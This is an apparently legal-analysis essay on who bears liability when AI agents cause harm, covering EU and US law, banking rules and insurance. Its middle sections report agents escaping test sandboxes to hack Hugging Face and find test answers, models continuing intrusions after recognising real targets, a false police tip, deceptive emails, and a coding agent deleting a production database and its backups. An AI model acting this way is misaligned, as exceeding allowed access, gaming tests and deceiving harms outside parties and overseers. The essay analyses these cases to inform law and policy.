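In September OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, according to The News International's *OpenAI calls for binding national AI safety framework* (2026). Safety rules don't by themselves change what a victim must prove, but American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as carelessness if the law was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of victim. So if a rule required agents to use only authorised passwords, the freight company might not have to argue about what a reasonable vendor would have done.

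Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If it overrode AB 316, Californians might gain the protection of a federal duty of care, but defendants might again be able to argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

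## Harm done in testing and internal use, before anything is sold

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI companies were still testing their models, whereas the furniture shop's agent was a finished product with a vendor and a paying customer. Much of the law on products applies only once a company supplies something to someone else, so lawyers disagree about whether it covers the testing incidents.

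### What happened in the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models did hacking exercises in a supposedly sealed environment, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were stuck on the exercises got onto the internet to look for the answers. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login details that people had left exposed online. Within two days, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers, and they took some private data. Most of the agents already had the answers and wrongly believed the test would also check how they had got them.

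A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI (2026) distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model" in its first disclosure, on 21 July, which suggests GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

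In one test the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour, including one at a security company, whose login details Claude then used. In the third, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

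In one incident that involved no hacking, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it already sells, to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The tip went to spam, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September.

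| Victim | Models | Date of the incident | Company traced it | Company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Unreleased prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol | From 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three organisations | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research test model | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Philadelphia police | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

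LASST, a public-interest law group, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 29 September. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone to access it (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Constantin reported that LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. California filed its own suit in November (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). Both cases are at an early stage.

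It makes little difference to these claims that OpenAI was only testing. The computer crime law applies to access, whether or not anyone has sold the software involved. AB 316, which LASST also cites, covers developing and using AI, so it doesn't depend on a sale either.

LASST faces other difficulties. OpenAI can argue that it did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face until 20 July, and knowing that agents are out of control is not quite the same as knowing that they are in a particular company's servers. The computer crime law also lets the computer's owner or lessee claim compensation, and LASST is neither. Hugging Face's chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

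### The AI Act's exclusion for testing

Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exemption is reasonable because a developer has to test an unfinished system to find out whether it meets the Act's requirements.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official disagreed about escapes. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market.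 Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a stronger argument that such tests should be regulated than that the AI Act already regulates them. Nothing in Article 2(8) ends the exclusion when a model escapes. OpenAI did not supply its prototype to anyone, so it never placed it on the market. Scannell therefore seems right about escape alone.

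The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI meant its test to stay sealed, so the Hugging Face break-in fits this definition poorly. The police tip fits better, because Anthropic deliberately sent its model to live websites. But Anthropic was already selling that model, so the exclusion may never have applied to the test. One false tip in Philadelphia is also unlikely to count as a large-scale risk to the EU.

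### Putting a system into service for own use

The Act can also apply to a company with no customers. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service if it supplies the system for first use to a deployer, or for its own use in the Union, for the system's intended purpose.

Suppose an AI laboratory in Paris has an unreleased agent that screens job applicants. While engineers test it on invented CVs, Article 2(8) exempts their work from the EU AI Act. Once the laboratory lets the agent choose between real applicants to its graduate scheme, it has put the system into service, even if it never planned to sell the agent. From December 2027, it would then have the duties of both developer and deployer of a high-risk system.

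This could become important because companies sometimes use models long before they release them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before its public release. But the rule on own use would be hard to apply to the July tests, because it requires use in the Union for the intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was not an intended purpose. The rule also refers to AI systems, whereas the duties on systemic risk apply to models.

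Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and the rights of natural persons are not affected. The first condition could be hard to meet if the laboratory's engineers rely on the model to build the products it sells, and the second after a break-in, since stolen records may contain personal data. However, a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

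OpenAI might also rely on Article 2(6), which excludes systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI called the prototype an "internal-only research model". The Commission could reply that a company that sells AI and uses its prototypes to improve later products does not develop those prototypes solely for scientific purposes.

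### Duties over the whole life of a model

The rules on systemic risk give the Commission a better argument that some duties begin before release. Article 55(1)(b) requires developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may stem from the "development" of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its placing on the market or use. The word "development" would add little if all these duties began only on release. Recital 114 also refers to measures along the model's entire lifecycle, which the Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines treat as starting with the main training run.

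The objection is that Article 55 binds only "providers", and Article 3(3) defines the provider of a model as a company that develops it and places it on the market. OpenAI is the provider of a model it sells in Europe, but it is hard to see how it could be the provider of a prototype it never released. On this reading, Article 55 covers the past development of models a company sells, and perhaps models it is about to sell, but not those it keeps for itself.

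The exclusion covers testing "prior to" a model's release, so the answer may differ for each model in the table. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exclusion would not cover further tests of it, and OpenAI would have to manage the risks those tests created. The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, but the Commission would have to establish whether Anthropic ran each test before or after releasing the model in Europe.

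The prototype is a harder case. Under the Commission's guidelines, later versions that a company develops from the same main training run count as one model, so the Commission could ask whether OpenAI's prototype came from the same run as a model on sale. If it didn't, OpenAI has the better argument under the Act's text, and the Commission's strongest case would concern the model that did less of the damage to Hugging Face.

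More than a year before the break-in, lawyers were already asking what effect the Act has during development, according to *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025). MLex (2026) reported in September that the incidents had raised the question of whether lawmakers should update the Act to cover models still in testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, see gaps in the law when companies' experiments harm others. The Commission's scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use in Europe.

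### From information requests to formal proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines.

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported that by early September the Commission had sent a first round of requests about cybersecurity, safety and copyright to developers it did not name. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Five days later Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic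 were among the recipients, and that the AI Office had found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That view relies more on the lifecycle argument than on the comparison with a virus. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

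The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company can also be fined for refusing a request or giving misleading answers, even if it has broken no other rule.

The companies may have another defence, because every incident in the table happened before the AI Office could issue fines. But the duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission could argue that a risk assessment that was inadequate in July remained so in August, when fines became possible.

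### Product liability before a sale

Product liability law has a timing gap, because Article 11(1)(a) of the Product Liability Directive excuses a manufacturer that has neither placed its product on the market nor put it into service. If the vendor of the piano teacher's household agent gave a free test version to 50 volunteers, that would count as placing it on the market, and the Directive would protect them. But if the vendor tested the agent in its own office, and the agent got online and switched off a stranger's boiler, causing the pipes to burst, the stranger would probably have no claim under the Directive.

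The vendor's own use of the agent might seem to help the stranger, because the Directive defines "putting into service" as a product's first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar point under the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had ruined a donor kidney by flushing it with a defective fluid from the laboratory of another hospital run by the same public authority. The court held that the authority could not rely on the fact that nobody had sold the fluid, because the hospital had used it to treat a patient.

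The court added that the defence does cover uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. An escaped prototype fits that description fairly well. A victim would have a better claim if an unfinished agent had caused damage while a laboratory was using it in its own business.

American product liability law has a similar limit. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, strict liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute defective products, so a laboratory that has done neither is not strictly liable under this rule, however dangerous its prototype is.

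### Carelessness during a test

A company can be liable for negligence before it sells a product. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was not selling the car, but that was no defence to a claim for careless testing, and it settled with her family within two weeks.

OpenAI's own account contains useful evidence for a claimant. One of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. OpenAI rebuilt the system and restarted the tests, and the agents were back online by 8 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen. A court might find that this explains the carelessness but does not excuse it, because a company is normally responsible for passing warnings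 between its own teams.

Anthropic's account is also candid, listing precautions that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs in real time. These seem a small burden compared with the harm, which could support a finding of negligence under Learned Hand's formula. California's rules of evidence don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to safeguards a company added afterwards, because companies might then hesitate to fix anything. But evidence of what a company knew before the incident is admissible.

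Laboratories can fairly object that these tests are themselves a precaution. Anthropic points out that it tests models before release because it doesn't yet know what they can do, and a company that feared lawsuits might test less. Negligence law can largely avoid this problem, because it would require OpenAI only to contain a hacking test properly. Strict liability would deter testing more.

The defence that nobody could have expected such an escape is also getting weaker. After the two companies' disclosures in July, the law firm Lowenstein concluded that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) soon reported more cases, in which models being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails.

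### Infrastructure rules and incident reports

An infrastructure operator has the same duties whether the agent that breaks in is for sale, being tested or stolen. But as with the Medicare portal, an operator can't report a break-in it doesn't know about. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed any intrusion.

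California's SB 53 goes some way towards regulating laboratories before they release anything, by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Its rule on reporting loss of control, for example, applies only if someone dies or is injured.

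### An employer's liability for a test

Vicarious liability doesn't depend on a sale, because an employer is responsible for work done on its behalf. If a bus company sends a trainee on a practice run and the trainee carelessly hits a cyclist, the company has to pay, even if the bus has no passengers.

Suppose Anthropic had hired a human security tester for the same exercise and assured them that every computer they could reach was fake, and the tester had then broken into a real company's computers. The break-in would fall within the scope of employment because the tester was doing the work Anthropic had assigned. The tester's honest mistake would not excuse the trespass to chattels.

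OpenAI's case is a little less clear. A human employee who broke into another company to copy the answers to a test might have been trying to look good rather than to serve the employer, and OpenAI could call that a frolic. But the employee would still have been working on the assigned exercise, and in *Limpus* the bus company had to pay even though its driver had used a forbidden method. The prototype had no career to advance, so it is harder to argue that its break-in served a purpose separate from the task.

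The quasi-employee view is the most favourable to victims on timing, but courts would have to accept that it applies to software and identify the employer when an outsider runs the test. Irregular, for example, supplied the environment in which Claude went online, and later found a similar case involving OpenAI's models. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests an American company's model, the Institute sets the task, but the company trained the model. Under Lior's approach, both could be principals if each had enough control.

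## Which losses are compensated and who pays

A victim who finds the right defendant and proves the claim may still recover very little, because each branch of law covers only some kinds of loss. Most of the agent incidents of 2026 injured nobody. Agents work inside computers, so when they misbehave they mostly destroy business data or lose money, and strict product liability in the EU largely excludes those losses.

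### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, used a stray access token to delete the main database of PocketOS, a car rental software company. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, kept the backups in the same storage volume, so the agent deleted those too. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup he could restore was three months old.

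On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from card payments, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

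Four companies might have prevented the deletion. PocketOS had stored the token, which Crane had created to manage web addresses. He didn't know it could also delete databases. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Anthropic trained the model. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, and he has contacted lawyers.

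If the same thing happened in Germany in 2027, probably nobody could claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive, however defective the agent was. PocketOS could not claim because it is a company. A sole trader who rents out cars is a natural person, but could not claim for the lost bookings because they are professional data. A driver who spent €80 on a taxi could not claim because they lost only money.

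### When an agent spends its user's money

JPMorgan Chase executives warned on the bank's earnings call of 13 October 2026 that customers could be liable if an agent from outside the bank used their login details to do something they didn't want, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The bank also blocks some services that let agents log in with a customer's password, and says it is working on a safer way to give agents access.

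Other banks have taken similar positions. Bank of America's email to customers made their responsibility subject to consumer protection law, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*. Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat any transaction by a customer's agent as authorised by the customer, "without further verification", according to Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*. The banks also have a commercial interest in these rules, because several are building their own AI assistants, as Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna*.

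*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that under Regulation E, a US payments rule, sharing a password shifts liability to the customer. A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer normally loses at most $50. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the customer gave the password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

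An AI agent isn't a person, but this may not help the customer. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the customer made the transfer. If it treats the agent's vendor as the person who received the password, the exception applies. The customer has a better argument if a thief took control of the agent and made the transfer, because the customer never gave the thief the password.

Banks can't use their terms to take away the protection that Regulation E gives. Lawyers expect disputes over how far that protection extends, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. Regulators are reportedly examining banks' policies on agentic AI (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

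Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a holiday flat, and the agent sends $4,000 to a fake letting site. The bank will probably refuse a refund because the customer authorised the agent to pay. American product liability law seldom covers purely financial loss. If the agent costs $20 a month and the vendor's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, the customer could recover at most $240 from the vendor.

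Few people are in this position yet. Charles Schwab's chief executive said the brokerage didn't often have to block an agent (Barmann, 2026, *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts*).

A bank might also sue the agent's vendor. In March a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon customers' accounts, even though the customers had given it access (Competition Policy International, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). An appeal was pending in June. If courts apply the same reasoning to banks, banks could keep agents out of customers' accounts, but that would not refund the $4,000.

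### Pure economic loss and lost data

In the English case *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a factory's furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the metal in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it, because that lost profit followed from damage to property. It recovered nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches during the power cut, because that was pure economic loss.

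It is often unclear whether deleted data counts as property damage or pure economic loss. German negligence law protects property but not money as such. German courts have treated the deletion of data from a claimant's own disk as property damage, but a company that rents cloud storage doesn't own the disk. American courts have disagreed about whether data is property at all. French law has no general bar on pure economic loss, so a French company could avoid the question.

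The fear of unlimited claims is a better reason to deny compensation when somebody cuts a power cable, which can stop work in a whole town, than when an agent takes money from an account. The refund agent in the hypothetical marketplace case charged definite sums to particular merchants, so requiring repayment would not lead to unlimited claims. The merchant's lost contract is harder, because the loss could spread to the merchant's suppliers and staff. A court could reasonably allow the claim for the wrongful charges and refuse the one for the contract.

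### A loss of €255,000

Suppose a company in Cologne digitises people's home videos and stores the files. It also sells access to an index of local newspapers that its staff spent years compiling. The director tells an AI agent to move everything to a cheaper cloud server by Monday. The agent deletes the old copy and its backups before the new copy is complete.

Rebuilding the index costs €200,000, and the company loses €50,000 in profit while it is closed. Fifty customers also lose their videos, and each pays €100 to have the original tapes digitised again. The vendor charges the company €200 a month. The vendor's terms cap its liability at a year's fees (€2,400) and exclude lost profits.

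The company bought the agent on 9 December 2026. The Directive covers the agent only because the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start of the new rules a day earlier.

| Legal approach | The company's data (€200,000) | The company's profit (€50,000) | The customers' files (€5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU product liability | Nothing | Nothing | €5,000 from the vendor or the laboratory, if the agent was defective |
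| Service: contract | Up to €2,400 from the vendor, if it broke the contract | Nothing | €5,000 from the company, unless it proves it was not at fault |
| Service: negligence | Possibly all of it from a careless laboratory, if the data counts as property | The same | Possibly €5,000 from whoever was careless |
| Critical infrastructure rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Quasi-employee | Nothing, because the company is the employer | Nothing | €5,000 from the company |

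The customers can claim their €5,000 in several ways, but they can collect it only once. The vendor could contest their product liability claim by arguing that the company's storage business made the videos professional data, which the European Union's directive excludes. The customers' own use of the videos seems a more sensible test, but recital 22 doesn't settle which test applies.

The company does much worse. If the cap holds, it recovers €2,400 of its €250,000 loss, or about 1%. The cap may not hold under German law, because standard terms can't exclude or cap liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. Supplying an agent that can delete the only backups without asking anyone might count as gross negligence, although the vendor would answer that the director had given the agent permission to delete files.

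Treating the agent as an employee makes no difference to the company's own loss. If a human clerk had deleted the index by mistake, the company would also have borne most or all of the €250,000, because German courts limit what employees owe for mistakes at work and few clerks could pay such a sum. Defenders of the present rules can fairly argue that a business replacing a clerk with software shouldn't expect better protection against mistakes than it had before.

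### Disclaimers and indemnities

The party that compensates the victim may not bear the cost, because companies use contracts to pass it on. A disclaimer limits what a company owes the other party to the contract. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's liability. AI vendors commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but a customer often has to indemnify the vendor against claims arising from the customer's use of the software.

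In the Cologne case, the 50 customers might sue the vendor under the Directive and recover their €5,000. The vendor could then demand that sum from the company under an indemnity clause. The Directive stops a manufacturer from limiting its liability to the injured person, but not from recovering the money from another business. German courts are hostile to standard terms that make a customer pay regardless of fault, so the company might defeat the clause. If the clause held, the company, as deployer, would pay for a liability that the EU had placed on the manufacturer.

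Large deployers can make compliance demands of their suppliers. In February 2026, JPMorgan Chase told suppliers in a letter, *Providers of AI systems carrying transparency obligations under national and supra-national laws*, to make sure their AI systems met legal requirements that the bank relies on for its own compliance. A company that pays its vendor €200 a month for an agent can't expect much response to a similar letter.

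The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by Competition Policy International, points out that such contracts "do not bind consumers or regulators". It adds that courts may look closely at a disclaimer by a company that controlled the agent in practice. The Future of Life Institute proposes banning indemnities that protect the laboratory, as well as waivers in terms of service. This would keep the cost with the laboratory, though the laboratory would probably recover some of it by raising prices.

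### Defendants who cannot pay

Suppose a court decides that the laboratory was 60% responsible for the customers' €5,000 loss and the vendor 40%, but the vendor is bankrupt. If each defendant owes only its own share, the customers get €3,000. Under joint and several liability, they can collect the full €5,000 from the laboratory, which is left with a worthless €2,000 claim against the vendor.

The Directive uses joint and several liability, and the Future of Life Institute bill would too, although many American states have restricted or abolished it. Under the bill, courts dividing the cost among defendants would have to consider how much each had known about the model's behaviour and risks.

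Laboratories object that they would become insurers of every badly run start-up that uses their models. The objection is reasonable, but someone has to bear a bankrupt vendor's share of the compensation. The laboratory chose to do business with the vendor, while the customers may never have heard of the vendor. A laboratory could also require its business customers to carry insurance.

Joint liability helps a victim only if at least one defendant can pay. Article 8(5) of the Directive lets member states use compensation schemes for victims when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, or when the Directive makes nobody liable. It doesn't require them to set one up. An agent that held its own assets, as in the A-corp proposal, could pay only as much as it owned.

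Open-weight models make it more likely that an injured person will have no defendant to sue. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer may be a group of volunteers, a foreign company with no European office or a start-up that has since closed. Developers can't recall downloaded copies or watch how people use them.

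The Directive partly solves this problem for private victims. If the Cologne company had built its agent on a free model from volunteers, the company would itself be a manufacturer, because the definition includes a business that develops a product for its own use. Its customers could claim their €5,000 from it, but it would have nobody to sue for its own €250,000. A commercial laboratory that gives away weights to attract buyers for its paid services could argue that it charged nothing for the model, but a court might still treat the release as commercial.

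Under the Future of Life Institute bill, a developer that released a model's weights would count as a manufacturer if the release enabled the harmful deployment. The developer could not use a modification, such as the removal of safety training, as a defense if it should have known the release would enable it. Victims could then sue the developer, but they could not collect a judgment if the company had closed.

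### What insurers cover and exclude

For many victims, compensation will depend on whether somebody had insurance. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording, to ordinary business liability policies. The clauses exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI, defined broadly enough to include most agents built on language models. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a wider exclusion, which applies to any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurers don't have to use these clauses, so two similar businesses may have different protection.

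The new clauses may change little for an incident like the one at PocketOS, because the standard American business liability policy already excluded the loss of electronic data. A vendor would need professional liability insurance to cover a customer's financial losses, which is one of the policies Berkley's exclusion targets.

Cyber insurance is more useful to the business that lost the data, because it usually pays to restore data and often covers lost profits. But some policies apply only to attacks or unauthorised access, and the PocketOS agent used a valid token. A business in that position would need a policy that also covers accidents and system failures.

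A few specialist insurers cover AI systems. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. AIUC, an American start-up, insures agents that pass its audit. If the audit tests the behaviour that causes claims, it gives vendors a reason to improve their safeguards before anyone suffers a loss.

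If one company in 1,000 suffered a €250,000 loss each year, the average cost would be €250 per company, and insurance would be affordable even after the insurer added its expenses and profit. Insurers worry more that many companies will suffer the loss at the same time. If a faulty model update caused the same damage at 10,000 companies on one day, the losses would total €2.5 billion. An insurer can't spread that risk by selling more policies to users of the same model.

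### Whether developers or deployers should pay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. With AI agents, who that is depends on which precaution would have prevented the accident.

Suppose the Cologne vendor has 5,000 customers and could add a confirmation step before any deletion for €100,000, or €20 per customer. If each customer had to build its own for €500, the total would be €2.5 million. The vendor can add the step for less, and making it liable gives it a reason to do so.

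Backups are different because the vendor doesn't know which of its customers' files are worth €200,000 and which are worthless. If a separate backup costs a customer €600 a year and would prevent a €250,000 loss, it is worth buying once the annual chance of losing the data exceeds 0.24%. A customer that expected the vendor to cover every loss would have less reason to buy one.

One argument for making developers pay is that most deployers cannot test a model. Another is that the price of an agent should reflect the harm it does, because if customers bear all the losses, an unsafe agent may look cheaper than a safe one. Developers also write the contracts, so a rule that lets them disclaim liability will usually leave the cost with businesses that had little choice about the terms.

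People who want deployers to pay argue first that deployers control what an agent can access. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who sets an agent's default behaviour, from the deployer, who supplies its passwords and spending limits, and the user, who makes the immediate request. He argues that access usually determines how much damage an agent can do. Making developers pay for all the damage could also be unfair to careful customers. A vendor that can't see how well each business protects its data would have to charge them all a similar price, so businesses with good backups would subsidise those with none.

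The evidence in the PocketOS case is also split among the three companies. Railway could show which command it received, Cursor what instructions the agent had, and PocketOS where it had stored the token. The agent also wrote what Crane called a confession, listing the rules it had broken, but The Verge cautions that a chatbot's account of itself can be unreliable. A company that holds the relevant logs should have to produce them, but holding them is not a good reason to make it pay for a loss somebody else could have prevented.

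The case for making developers pay is strongest when the people harmed are outside the contract. The 50 customers in Cologne didn't choose the agent, negotiate its terms or decide what it could delete, so they should be able to collect from either business and let the two settle how to split the bill. Contracts and insurance are better suited to the company's own loss, as long as the vendor disclosed the dangers it knew about. Crane says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do. PocketOS could still have kept a recent backup with another provider, which would have saved most of its data whatever the token allowed.
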